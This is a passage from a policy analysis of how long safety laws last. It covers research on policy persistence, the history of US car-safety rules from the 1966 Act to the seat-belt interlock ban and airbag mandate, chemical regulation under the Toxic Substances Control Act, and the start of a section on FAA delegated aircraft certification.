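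Brenner and Fazekas argue that assessments make a law look technical and less political, so a new majority has less reason to tinker with it. They interpret the result as an association and do not claim that assessments cause stability. Governments may assess the bills they have prepared carefully, which would probably last longer anyway. Assessment quality varied a great deal. Britain had one of the most thorough systems in the world, while in Hungary a political body reviewed the assessments. The observation period is also short, so the study is better evidence about early tinkering than about survival over decades.

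### Close referendums and declining salience

In most of these studies, laws that last may differ from laws that don't in unmeasured ways, such as popularity, so durability may reflect what the public wanted all along. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to avoid this problem in a 2023 paper on more than 800 state policies that US voters had decided in close referendums since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* reprints the paper's abstract.

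Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. A proposal with 50.5 percent of the vote and one with 49.5 percent probably had nearly the same public support, but only the first became law. He took referendums within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold and checked whether some version of each policy was in force decades later. Any large gap between the proposals that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed is probably an effect of passing.

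Policies that had barely passed were more likely to be in force than those that had barely failed, by over 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. At 100 years, the shares in force were a little under 80 percent and a little under 40 percent. Many of the failed proposals passed in the first decade or two after the vote, but few did later. Freitas-Groff also looked at state legislation, acts of Congress and referendums in other countries, and found broadly similar persistence in smaller samples.

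The most likely cause in his analysis is that public interest in an issue usually peaks when it reaches the ballot and falls back to normal after the vote. Few people then bother to repeal a policy that passed or revive one that failed, even if they would vote for the change. Consistent with this, policies persisted less when they had received more news coverage before the campaign or directly affected more people, though the differences were modest.

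Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies changed voters' minds or built their own support over time. This counts against the theory of policy feedback but doesn't refute it, because an average over hundreds of varied policies could hide strong feedback in a few, such as rules that require companies to invest in expensive equipment. But it does mean a policy can last without feedback, simply because nobody gets around to removing it.

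An 80 percent chance of being in force after a century implies an average loss of about 0.2 percent a year. At the 3.8 percent annual rate for Lewis's agencies, only about 2 percent would survive that long. The rates differ partly because Lewis counted an agency as ended when it changed its name, place and functions, while Freitas-Groff counted a policy as present if some version of it was still operative. Legislators also revisit programs and agencies every year in the budget, whereas a typical state law doesn't need to be renewed. The referendum figure also includes policies that a legislature repealed and then restored, because it records only whether the policy was in force at a particular date.

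The referendums were close votes, so they are weaker evidence about proposals with wide support. Freitas-Groff's simulations suggest that passing a proposal with more than 55 percent support makes about 25 percent less difference after a century, because a popular proposal that fails will often pass later anyway. Policies that legislators can adjust up or down also persisted less, which matters more for safety laws. Failed tax measures and failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Safety provisions are usually adjustable in this way, since their thresholds, deadlines and penalties are all open to bargaining.

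Declining public attention probably protects a safety duty less than it protects an ordinary state policy, because the companies that pay to comply with the duty don't forget it as the public does. Inattention can protect the duty only once those companies have lost interest too.

### How far the figures apply to safety provisions

Most of the American evidence covers agencies, spending programs and referendums, and little of it covers duties imposed on an industry. Such duties could last longer than programs because they cost the public little, or less long because the industry opposes them. None of these studies measures which effect is larger. The EU study of 169 acts is the closest match, but it counts reforms without distinguishing, for example, a stricter emission limit from a looser one.

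Counts of repeals, amendments and closed agencies also miss drift, so they can make a law look healthier than it is. A study that treats every amendment as a failure would make the opposite error when legislators amend a safety law to keep it up to date. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI systems on Thai law, found that 567 acts, or 55 percent of those it counted, amended or repealed existing statutes. Most of the court decisions it examined cited law that had since changed. A normally working legal system will produce many amendments, and few of them need to be damaging.

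The figures still give a rough baseline for judging individual cases. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has stood for 36 years. At a termination rate of 3.8 percent a year, only about one in four of Lewis's agencies would last that long. Most of the state policies that barely passed in Freitas-Groff's sample were in force in some version after a century, so 36 years is unremarkable by comparison. But that count included policies that had been changed, while the embryo limit is still 14 days.

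## US car safety: the 1966 Act and the ban on the seat-belt interlock

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act turned 60 in September 2026, so it would be a success if judged only by whether the statute survived. It gives a federal agency, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the power to set safety standards for new cars. The standards have fared worse. Congress banned one about a year after it took effect, and carmakers delayed another, on airbags, for roughly 25 years.

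### What Congress passed in 1966

Before 1966 the federal government regulated the safety of trains, aircraft and ships but left cars to the states. More than half the states had no vehicle inspection laws, and states had long accepted the carmakers' argument that drivers and roads caused accidents, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). The industry also believed that safety did not sell, according to the Federal Highway Administration's history of the Act. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on car safety in March 1965.

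The Johnson administration proposed the first bill, and Congress made it much stricter. The House version, for example, extended the standards to trucks and buses that another agency already regulated. The House passed its bill 371 to 0 and the Senate passed its own 76 to 0, according to a legislative history at the University of Delaware. Despite these unanimous votes, the bargaining was hard. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader recalls in *NHTSA's Past and Potential* (2006) that he spent months fighting the car companies and their lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, in both chambers.

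Carmakers lost the main argument, since they now had to meet federal standards for the first time, but they did better on the details. Each standard had to be practicable, "objective" and reasonable for the type of vehicle, as the lawyers Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst explain in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. A company could challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it. The maximum fine, $400,000, was small for what was then the country's largest private industry. Carmakers made good use of these terms, whoever had asked for them.

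The 1966 Act made cost a secondary consideration and let the agency order carmakers to develop devices they had no plans to sell, a power lawyers call technology forcing. Safety advocates had won both provisions, which at first mattered more than the agency's authority to oversee recalls of defective cars, added by Congress almost as an afterthought.

### How an airbag rule produced the interlock

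Around 1970 most Americans did not wear seat belts. NHTSA wanted cars to protect people even if they did nothing. It set out to require what it called passive restraints, mainly airbags and belts that fasten themselves, in Standard 208, its rule on protecting occupants in a crash.

Carmakers took their objections to the White House. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, told President Nixon in a secretly taped meeting that shoulder harnesses and headrests were "complete wastes of money," according to the Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, a collection of industry predictions about regulation. Iacocca favored the ignition interlock instead, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. In 1971 the agency ruled that an interlock could not count as passive because the occupant had to act. But after the meeting with Nixon and further political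 pressure, it included the interlock as an option in the standard it proposed that October. Under the final rule, cars built between August 1973 and August 1975 could have interlocks, and passive restraints would be compulsory after that.

Chrysler and other companies sued. In 1972 a federal appeals court rejected most of their objections but found that the agency had not described its crash-test dummies precisely enough, so the test was not "objective" as the Act required. The ruling struck down the requirements for airbags and automatic belts but left the interlock in place, probably by accident, because testing an interlock did not require a dummy.

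The interlock therefore became standard on 1974 models. A car would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were latched or pulled out more than four inches, according to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004). Engineers hoped this would defeat the two most popular ways of fooling earlier reminders, leaving the belt fastened behind the seat and tying a knot in it. A buzzer also sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip.

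Drivers hated the interlock. A sales letter in NHTSA's files offered a $4.98 gadget called Belt-Mate to owners tired of buckling up a briefcase, a bowling ball or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat. In February 1974, NHTSA (1974) told a correspondent that dealers could not disconnect the interlock as part of a sale, though the agency could not stop owners from doing so. Congress received many complaints.

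### The 1974 amendments

Congress already had a suitable bill, S. 355, which a Senate committee had approved in May 1973. It would make carmakers repair safety defects free of charge and would authorize the agency's funds. The committee's version did not mention interlocks. The version that House and Senate negotiators completed in 1974 included a Section 109 on occupant restraints, which had two quite different parts.

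The first part dealt with belts. No standard could require an interlock or let a carmaker comply by installing one, and the same applied to any belt buzzer that sounded beyond the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. The second part dealt with airbags. If NHTSA wanted to require any restraint other than belts, it had to hold a hearing and send the standard to Congress, which then had 60 days to veto it by a vote of both houses.

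Safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year. The Department of Transportation told the White House that the section banning them was "the most favorable compromise that was attainable," according to memos in the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, did not favor the section but thought the rest of the bill outweighed it. President Gerald Ford signed the bill in October 1974. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), he called the interlock "an unacceptable governmental intrusion" and urged Americans to wear seat belts anyway.

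The same law greatly strengthened the agency's recall powers. It required carmakers to repair defects for free, doubled the maximum fine to $800,000, and let the agency issue subpoenas. Carmakers gave up little on repairs, since most already fixed defects at no charge.

The evidence points mostly to the public, rather than the carmakers, as the source of the ban on interlocks. Ford Motor had championed the interlock as an alternative to airbags, so the ban took away a concession the industry had worked to obtain. The agency allowed interlocks because of lobbying, and nearly every new car had one because of the court ruling, but Congress would have had little reason to ban them if drivers had not been angry.

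The airbag veto is harder to attribute. Hardly any drivers had owned a car with airbags, so few could complain from experience. General Motors had urged the agency to drop the passive-restraint requirement, and the veto gave the whole industry a second chance to stop it. The White House file does not record who proposed the clause. Mashaw and Harfst read it as a way for Congress to rid the public of any further unwelcome rules, which is also plausible. Probably public anger got the subject into the bill and the industry's wishes influenced what the bill did about airbags.

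The interlock ban fits poorly with the theory that safety provisions are repealed because a few companies bear the costs. The interlock slightly inconvenienced millions of people every time they started their cars, and it protected them only in a crash they might never have. They objected without anyone having to organize them. A standard that changes how a factory builds a car is much less likely to provoke this kind of opposition than one that makes the car's owner do something.

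### From State Farm to the airbag mandate

The Carter administration reissued the passive-restraint rule in 1977, to take effect first for large cars in the 1982 model year, and Congress did not veto it within the 60 days allowed. In October 1981, before any company had to comply, the Reagan administration rescinded the rule. It argued that the benefits were uncertain because carmakers planned to use automatic belts that people could easily detach.

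State Farm, a car insurer that stood to pay for the injuries, sued the government. In 1983 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency had acted arbitrarily. The Court said that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. That month the Court also struck down a congressional veto in an immigration case, and its reasoning made the veto power over airbag rules that Congress had given itself in 1974 unconstitutional too.

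The *State Farm* ruling protects finished rules much better than unfinished ones. Joan Claybrook, who had worked on the 1966 Act as a congressional staffer, ran NHTSA under President Carter and started many rules. Much of that work was still pending when Reagan took office, and the new administration could drop it with little risk of losing in court. Claybrook's experience supports the usual advice to finish rules before the administration changes, but it also shows how hard that is when an agency's procedures can take longer than a presidential term.

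In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole reinstated the passive-restraint rule, which required carmakers to phase in passive restraints starting with the 1987 models. The requirement would be dropped if states with two-thirds of the US population passed belt-use laws that met federal criteria by April 1989. The industry paid for a campaign to get such laws passed. Many states passed belt-use laws, but too few of the laws met the criteria, so the rule stayed.

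The escape clause may have done more good than the rule. NHTSA later estimated that belts saved about 14,600 lives in 2002 and airbags about 2,500, and that the largest gains came with the belt laws. Some states would have passed belt laws anyway, so the clause accounts for only part of those gains.

Carmakers could still satisfy the rule with automatic belts. The main obstacle to anything stricter was John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1981 and whose district included Ford's headquarters. In nine years the Senate passed without opposition three bills with new safety mandates, and all three died in the House. In 1991 Congress finally passed an airbag mandate as part of a large highway law, which told NHTSA to require front airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year and in all light trucks a year later.

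By 1991 airbags were widely used, so the mandate cost the industry far less than it would have in the 1970s. This roughly fits the theory of policy feedback, except that most of the investment came before the mandate took full effect. The mandate was also harder to challenge in court than any agency rule, because judges do not require Congress to show that its decisions are reasonable.

### From rules to recalls

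Mashaw and Harfst see the airbag dispute as part of a larger change. They argue that Congress created NHTSA to write rules, but courts and politicians made rules hard to issue and recalls easy. The agency lost six of its ten court cases over rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was feasible, which the agency could rarely supply for devices it was trying to introduce. But in recall cases, judges accepted that more than a handful of failures in a safety-related part proved a defect, even if nobody had been hurt. Carmakers recalled about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 and more than 39 million in 1976–1980.

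The text of the Act changed much less than its use, so this is a fairly clear case of conversion, although the 1974 amendments encouraged the shift. If Mashaw and Harfst are right, the shift was also a poor exchange for safety, because a Congress-funded study found that vehicle failure caused only 2.4 percent of accidents. They acknowledge one more favorable econometric study, which found that recalling a model reduced its accidents by about 10 percent on average.

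Rulemaking weakened further under Reagan without any repeal. The agency's operating budget fell from $259 million in 1979 to $211 million in 1988, and nearly a third of its professional staff left. Raymond Peck, Reagan's first administrator and a former coal lobbyist, preferred delay to refusal. Delay can seldom be challenged successfully in court while officials are still studying a rule. When engineers proposed child-resistant hooks for rear seats at a dollar per car, Peck kept sending the proposal back, asking for one that cost 97 cents.

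Coglianese (2013), in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, disputes much of this. He agrees that the agency issued fewer rules, down from an average of 49 a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the following decade. But the timing of the decline does not match the court losses. The agency's worst losses came in 1972, and it then issued an average of 56 rules a year for four years. New proposals fell sharply only after October 1974, when Congress banned the interlock.

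The recall figures are also misleading, in this view, because they include recalls that companies started themselves. Defect recalls initiated by NHTSA fell just after the losses of 1972. Coglianese prefers other explanations for the decline in rules: the agency had already regulated most parts of the car, the public had lost interest, and the budget had shrunk. The agency won 61 percent of its cases outright over four decades, so the courts were not an insurmountable obstacle.

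Rulemaking also continued. Safety standards added an average of $268 to the cost of a car in 1968–1978 and $760 in 1991–2001, both in 2002 dollars. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the later rules were different. About 98 percent of the cost measured in 2001 came from standards already in force for 1974 models or from upgrades to two of them, on occupant restraints and side impacts. Rules issued after 2000 mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing or planning to install, so the industry had no reason to sue over them.

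Coglianese explains the causes better, but Mashaw and Harfst describe the result better, because a simple count of rules does not show whether a rule forces a new technology or endorses an old one. The courts were probably a smaller cause than Mashaw and Harfst first supposed, and the interlock a larger one. Marissa Golden, a political scientist who interviewed the agency's career staff about the Reagan years, found that they still remembered the lost cases and the interlock and wanted to avoid more embarrassments. If so, a single unpopular device made the agency more cautious about every other standard, but it is difficult to say how much more, because the recession of 1973–1975 and the falling budget came at about the same time.

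### Belt reminders and automatic braking in 2026

The 1974 limits were a reaction to one model year, but some lasted for decades. The airbag veto had ended by 1983, while the eight-second limit on buzzers stood until Congress rewrote the section in 2012, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2013). As of April 2026, the Code still bars NHTSA from requiring an interlock in a standard, but no longer bars it from allowing one. A carmaker could therefore use an interlock to meet a standard if the agency agreed.

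Public opinion changed well before the law did. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, about 80 percent of participants found a gearshift interlock acceptable and more than 80 percent favored stronger reminders, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. Only 32 percent favored an ignition interlock. The buzzer limit lasted 38 years, which fits Freitas-Groff's finding that policies often persist because few people bother to revisit them.

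Congress also told NHTSA in 2012 to start work on a seat-belt reminder for rear seats. The agency proposed a rule in 2023 and issued the final version on January 3, 2025, less than three weeks before the presidency changed hands. The rule also strengthened the front-seat warnings, which must now sound for at least 30 seconds if the belt stays unfastened. Carmakers were to comply by September 2026 for the front seats and September 2027 for the rear.

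Automakers asked for more time. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said that companies needed 24 to 36 months to check new software on one model, and that the rule gave them 15 months for all models. Consumer groups had argued that one year was enough for the rear seats. In April 2026, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) moved both deadlines to September 2028. The agency concluded that the delay would benefit society on balance, although it could not estimate the costs or the benefits. If the new date holds, the rear-seat reminder will have taken 16 years.

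The bigger dispute is over automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver fails to. A 2021 infrastructure law ordered NHTSA to require it, and the agency issued the standard in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. Many new cars already have such systems, but carmakers say they cannot make them perform as well as the standard requires. The Alliance sued in January 2025, calling the rule "practically impossible with available technology" (Insurance Journal, 2025). A week later the new administration postponed the rule's effective date to review the rule.

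*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that by April 2026 carmakers did not know whether, when or in what form the braking rule would take effect. The Transportation Department's 2026 agenda includes a plan to change both the first compliance date and the tests, according to the law firm Sidley. NHTSA has also delayed tougher criteria for its five-star safety ratings until the 2027 model year, after the industry complained that test procedures were missing (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*, 2025). The ratings inform buyers but do not bind carmakers, so NHTSA can change them as it likes. The braking rule is better protected, because NHTSA can delay or weaken it but would need Congress to remove the duty to have one.

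## US chemical safety: forty years of the Toxic Substances Control Act

The chemical industry fared better than carmakers, who in 1966 had to accept an agency with broad powers and then fight its rules one at a time. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over industrial chemicals, from solvents to flame retardants, but set such demanding conditions for using it that over the next 40 years the agency restricted only a handful of the chemicals already on sale. Congress rewrote the conditions in 2016, and courts and lobbies have been testing the new ones since.

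### What changed between 1971 and 1976

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory office, proposed the law in 1971. Under its plan, EPA could restrict the use or distribution of any substance the agency's administrator found hazardous to health or the environment. EPA could also prescribe the tests companies had to run.

Congress took five years to agree on the Toxic Substances Control Act. The House and Senate each passed bills in 1972 and 1973, but they could not settle the law's scope, its cost, or how closely EPA should screen new chemicals before sale. Contamination scandals then made further delay harder to defend. PCBs, a family of oily insulating fluids, had polluted the Hudson River, and a flame retardant had contaminated cattle feed in Michigan. The final bill passed the House 360 to 35 and the Senate 73 to 6, and President Ford signed it in October 1976.

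Some of the bargaining made the law stronger. Congress banned most uses of PCBs by name and required companies to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical. The damaging concessions concerned chemicals already in commerce. The Council had written "hazard," but Congress used "unreasonable risk" and left it undefined. EPA had to consider the economic consequences before it restricted anything, then choose the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. Rothschild (2023) explains in *Unreasonable Risk* that chemicals already on the market could stay there without safety tests. EPA's first inventory listed about 62,000 of them.

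### How the clauses worked together

Suppose that in 1985 EPA suspected a common solvent of causing cancer. Because the solvent was on sale before 1976, the manufacturer did not have to test its toxicity unless EPA ordered it to. EPA could do so only by writing a formal rule, after showing that the solvent might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were heavily exposed to it. The agency therefore often needed some evidence of danger before it could require tests.

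If the tests did show a risk, EPA had to propose a restriction and hold hearings at which companies could cross-examine its witnesses. It had to estimate what the restriction would cost, what the solvent was worth to its users and what they might use instead, and show that no milder measure would be enough. Finally, a court would ask whether "substantial evidence" supported the decision, a stricter test than in the airbag case, where the Supreme Court asked only whether the highway safety agency had acted arbitrarily.

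A manufacturer could contest each step and keep selling the solvent in the meantime. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. The five included PCBs, which Congress itself had decided to restrict, and asbestos, for which a court had overturned most of the restrictions.

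New chemicals got a little more scrutiny, but EPA had 90 days to object and usually had little information. Only about 15 percent of companies' notices included any health or safety test data, according to the same GAO report. Even this light review gave companies a reason to keep using old chemicals, which faced none. Established producers therefore gained something from the Act, as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict.

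Congress built policy drift into the Toxic Substances Control Act from the start, whereas drift usually sets in years after a law passes. The Act could protect people from existing chemicals only if EPA kept adding to a nearly empty list of restrictions, and it made each addition very difficult. The list stayed short while the inventory of chemicals grew past 80,000.

### The asbestos ban

EPA chose asbestos as its test case because the evidence against it was so strong. By the 1960s scientists widely agreed that it caused lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). The agency announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule, and in 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, depending on how toxic each was and how soon substitutes would be ready. EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future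 benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court also set out what the agency should have done.

- *Try the milder options first.* EPA had compared a world with no further regulation with a world without asbestos. The judges wanted it to start with the least burdensome measure, such as a warning label, and work out the costs and benefits of each option on the way up to a ban. For ten products with six milder options each, that would mean 60 estimates before the agency reached the first ban.
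- *Count the benefits properly.* EPA had counted only lives saved up to 2000 and treated the rest as "unquantified." The court refused to let such benefits justify any cost, however high. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each.
- *Examine the substitutes.* Some likely replacements were themselves carcinogens, and EPA had declined to assess their risks. Where no substitute existed, it needed a stronger case for a ban.
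- *Disclose the method in time.* EPA had revealed a key way of estimating exposure only after the public hearings had closed.

EPA's 13-year limit on counting benefits was a serious error, because asbestos diseases often appear decades after exposure. The court noted that a 20-year-old starting work that year would still be at risk more than 30 years after EPA stopped counting. But the judges also told EPA to discount each benefit from the date of injury instead of the date of exposure, which would have offset some of the increase in estimated benefits from a longer count. At 3 percent a year, a death avoided 30 years from now counts as about 0.41 of a death avoided today.

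The ruling left EPA free to try again. The judges sent the rule back for reconsideration, agreed that the Act was a proper way to regulate a hazard spread over many industries, and left the ban in place for products no longer on the market. EPA officials told Congress that the ban was "not a dead issue." But EPA never reissued it, and officials later told GAO that the agency would probably not attempt another comprehensive ban on any chemical.

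### Was the statute to blame?

Rothschild disputes the view, held for two decades by environmental groups, many legislators and EPA itself, that if the Act could not ban asbestos, it could not ban any chemical. She draws on EPA's internal records, some of them released for the first time at her request. Much of the ten-year delay in regulating asbestos came from the White House budget office, which the asbestos industry had lobbied heavily. The office insisted that EPA hand asbestos over to the workplace safety agency, arguing that the Act was meant only to fill gaps left by other laws.

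EPA also weakened its own case. According to Rothschild, officials ignored risks to the general population, left out known diseases and assumed that protective equipment would shield workers, against the advice of many agency experts. They then refused on principle to put a dollar value on the deaths they had counted. Rothschild argues that standard methods of the time would have shown that the benefits exceeded the costs.

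Her evidence on why this ban failed is strong, and the court's opinion partly supports it, since the judges criticized EPA's arithmetic at length. It is less convincing as a defense of the statute. The budget office's gap-filling argument and the cross-examination that slowed the hearings both relied on the text of the Act. With better economists, EPA might have won the asbestos case, but it would still have had to repeat the exercise for each of thousands of chemicals with weaker evidence behind them. The clauses probably did more to limit how many chemicals EPA could take on than to decide any single case. Moe thought the losers of a legislative fight ask for this kind of procedural burden.

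### Why industry came to want a new law

Before 2016, the Act was the only major environmental statute that Congress had never updated. Companies that benefited from a weak federal law had little reason to want a stronger one until the states began to act.

By the 2010s states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, including bans on certain flame retardants and plastic softeners. Because companies can't easily make a different product for each state, many reformulated to meet the strictest rule. After Maine restricted bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all its products. In 2011 the head of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, asked Congress for a uniform federal system to replace "ill-conceived" state laws.

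Two other pressures worked in the same direction. REACH, a European Union regulation in force since 2007, requires companies to supply safety data on the chemicals they sell in the EU, so many American exporters were already paying for tests. Public trust had also fallen. When the federal government could not vouch for a product, parents' groups and retailers made their own lists of chemicals to avoid, which manufacturers found harder to predict than a regulator. This is an example of the process Galvin and Hacker describe, in which conflicting local rules eventually persuade the groups that gained from drift to support an update.

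Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, had introduced reform bills since 2005 without success. In 2013, shortly before his death, he agreed on a compromise with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican. The eventual law is named after Lautenberg.

Because of the asbestos case, the Democrats' priority was to remove cost from the decision on whether a risk is unreasonable, and they succeeded. In exchange, Republicans obtained wider pre-emption of state law, which Senator James Inhofe called "the most contentious issue of the negotiations."

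| | 1976 Act | After the 2016 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk unreasonable? | EPA weighs health against economic effects | EPA may not consider costs |
| Which restriction? | The least burdensome that protects adequately | Whatever ends the unreasonable risk, after considering costs |
| Existing chemicals | No duty to review them | EPA must evaluate them in order of priority, with deadlines |
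| Tests | EPA needs a formal rule | EPA can issue an order |
| New chemicals | Sale allowed after 90 days unless EPA objects | EPA must make a safety finding first |
| Court review | Substantial evidence | Substantial evidence |
| State restrictions | Mostly allowed until EPA regulates the same risk | Blocked once EPA finds no unreasonable risk or issues its own rule, and new ones often blocked during a review |

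States kept the restrictions they had adopted before April 22, 2016. Some Democrats and environmental groups still opposed the deal because many states had stricter standards than the EPA's. The House passed the final text 403 to 12 in May 2016, the Senate passed it by voice vote in June, and President Obama signed it on June 22.

Industry gained pre-emption of state rules, which takes effect when EPA decides that a chemical is safe enough, and industry spends nothing to defend it. The safety side gained a better procedure, which protects people only if EPA finishes a rule, a later administration keeps it and a court upholds it. Rothschild concludes that Democrats struck the wrong bargain, because the first Trump administration could use narrow risk evaluations to find no unreasonable risk and so block state regulation as well.

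### The first rules in court

EPA did issue rules under the new Act. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported, including those in gaskets, aftermarket brakes and the filters that some chlorine plants use. Phase-out periods run from months to years. The second Trump administration said it would reconsider the rule, then dropped the idea in July 2025, according to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman 2026), a lawyer's account of the litigation.

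The challenge went to the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the 1989 ban. Chemical associations said the ban went too far, while the steelworkers' union, firefighters and public health groups said it did not go far enough. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, the court dismissed all of their challenges on November 19, 2026, because none of the groups had shown that the rule harmed it or its members in a way that gave it the right to sue.

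The associations' opening brief had made almost no argument on this point. Olin, the only company in the case that the rule directly regulated, had withdrawn in May. Had it stayed, the court would probably have had to decide whether the ban was lawful. The rule therefore survived because of its opponents' procedural mistake, and the ruling does not help EPA defend future rules. The ban is still in a strong position, since the Act allows only 60 days to challenge a new rule in court. A future administration could repeal it, but would have to go through rulemaking and defend its reasons.

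Methylene chloride is a paint stripper and industrial solvent that causes cancer. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, EPA studied 53 of its uses and found an unreasonable risk in 47, according to a law firm's memorandum, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026). Under President Biden, EPA replaced these separate findings with one for the whole chemical. In 2024 it banned most uses and limited workers' exposure in the rest to an average of 2 parts per million over eight hours, compared with 25 under the existing workplace standard (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

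EPA's support for its own rule weakened in May 2025, after the presidency had changed hands, when the agency told the court that it would no longer defend two of its positions (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). At the June hearing, Judge Edith Jones called the rule "very, very, very stringent" (Borst, *Judges grill Trump admin over ‘blurry’ defense of toxics rule*, 2025).

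On September 15, 2026, the court threw out both the rule and the risk finding behind it. Jones reports that the judges required a finding for each use and rejected EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. In 1989 EPA had assumed the opposite and so understated the benefits of the asbestos ban, which means both assumptions left its rules open to attack. The use-by-use requirement alone might not save many uses, given the 47 findings of 2020, but Bergeson (2026) reports in *The East Fork Decision* that the court also found the underlying risk assessment arbitrary and inconsistent with the best available science.

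The 2016 negotiators deleted the "least burdensome" test, which was widely blamed for the asbestos defeat. They kept the "substantial evidence" standard, which the court had also relied on in 1991, and it became the most useful clause for the industry. Rothschild warned in 2023 that risk evaluations would raise the same disputes over exposure and protective equipment as cost-benefit analysis had, and the methylene chloride ruling supports her.

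The new rules are also at risk when administrations change. In December 2025 the same court paused a challenge to a rule on perchloroethylene, a degreasing solvent, so that EPA could revise the rule, including its exposure limit of 0.14 parts per million (Bloomberg Law, *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule*, 2025). The Biden administration had finished the rule only in December 2024. As with airbags in 1981, a new administration reopened a rule before companies had done much of the work to comply.

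### Fees that expire

The 2016 Act lets EPA charge chemical companies part of the cost of reviewing their products, but only for ten years. The fees were due to lapse at the end of September 2026, while the duties to evaluate and restrict chemicals have no end date.

As the fees came up for renewal, companies complained that EPA took far longer than 90 days to clear new chemicals, and they wanted narrower reviews. Early in 2026, the House and Senate held hearings on draft bills that would have both renewed the fees and amended the Act. The Senate draft concentrated on new chemicals. Anyone who blocked such a bill would also have blocked fees that EPA needed to carry out the law.

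The tactic had not worked by the autumn. Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson 2026). A stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on September 2 extended the fees, but only until December 11, 2026. Here a must-pass bill protected the Act by letting Congress renew the fees without reopening the Act's duties. A lapse could also have hurt industry, since fewer reviewers would mean slower approvals.

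Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, as Aidala (2026) notes in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*. The new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters of the draft bills have only a few weeks left under Republican control, and even now they would need Democratic votes in the Senate. After that, the industry will have to offer something in return for the changes it wants, as it did in 2016. Democrats would also struggle to reverse the methylene chloride ruling by statute, because President Trump could veto the bill. The most likely result is another extension of the fees with no other changes. If Congress lets the fees lapse, EPA will have the same deadlines for evaluating chemicals but less money to meet them.

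## US aircraft certification: delegation, the 737 MAX and the 2020 reform

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also depends on a law that Congress has to renew every few years, and aircraft makers have used the renewals more effectively than chemical companies did in 2026. The renewals of 2012 and 2018 both pushed the FAA to let companies certify more of their own designs. Then two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and in 2020 Congress tightened the certification rules again. Two years later it exempted Boeing from one of the new requirements, but attached conditions.

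### How a manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

An airliner design needs a type certificate, and each aircraft built to that design needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. For more than 50 years the FAA has delegated some of the checks behind these certificates to qualified people outside the government. Regulators in other countries do the same.

Since the late 2000s the FAA has delegated some certification work to large companies through a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Each company sets up a unit of its own employees to check, on the FAA's behalf, whether a design meets the rules. Boeing pays the employees in its unit, but they act for the government when they sign a finding. The FAA is supposed to assess novel or safety-critical features itself, leave well-understood ones to the unit, and review the unit's work before issuing the type certificate.

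In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The practical case for delegation is strong. The FAA has limited staff, a manufacturer's engineers know a new system better than any inspector could, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. But the FAA relies on the manufacturer's own certification unit to tell it which features deserve a closer look. The same problem could arise with outside auditors whom AI companies choose and pay.

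### What the 2012 and 2018 renewals changed

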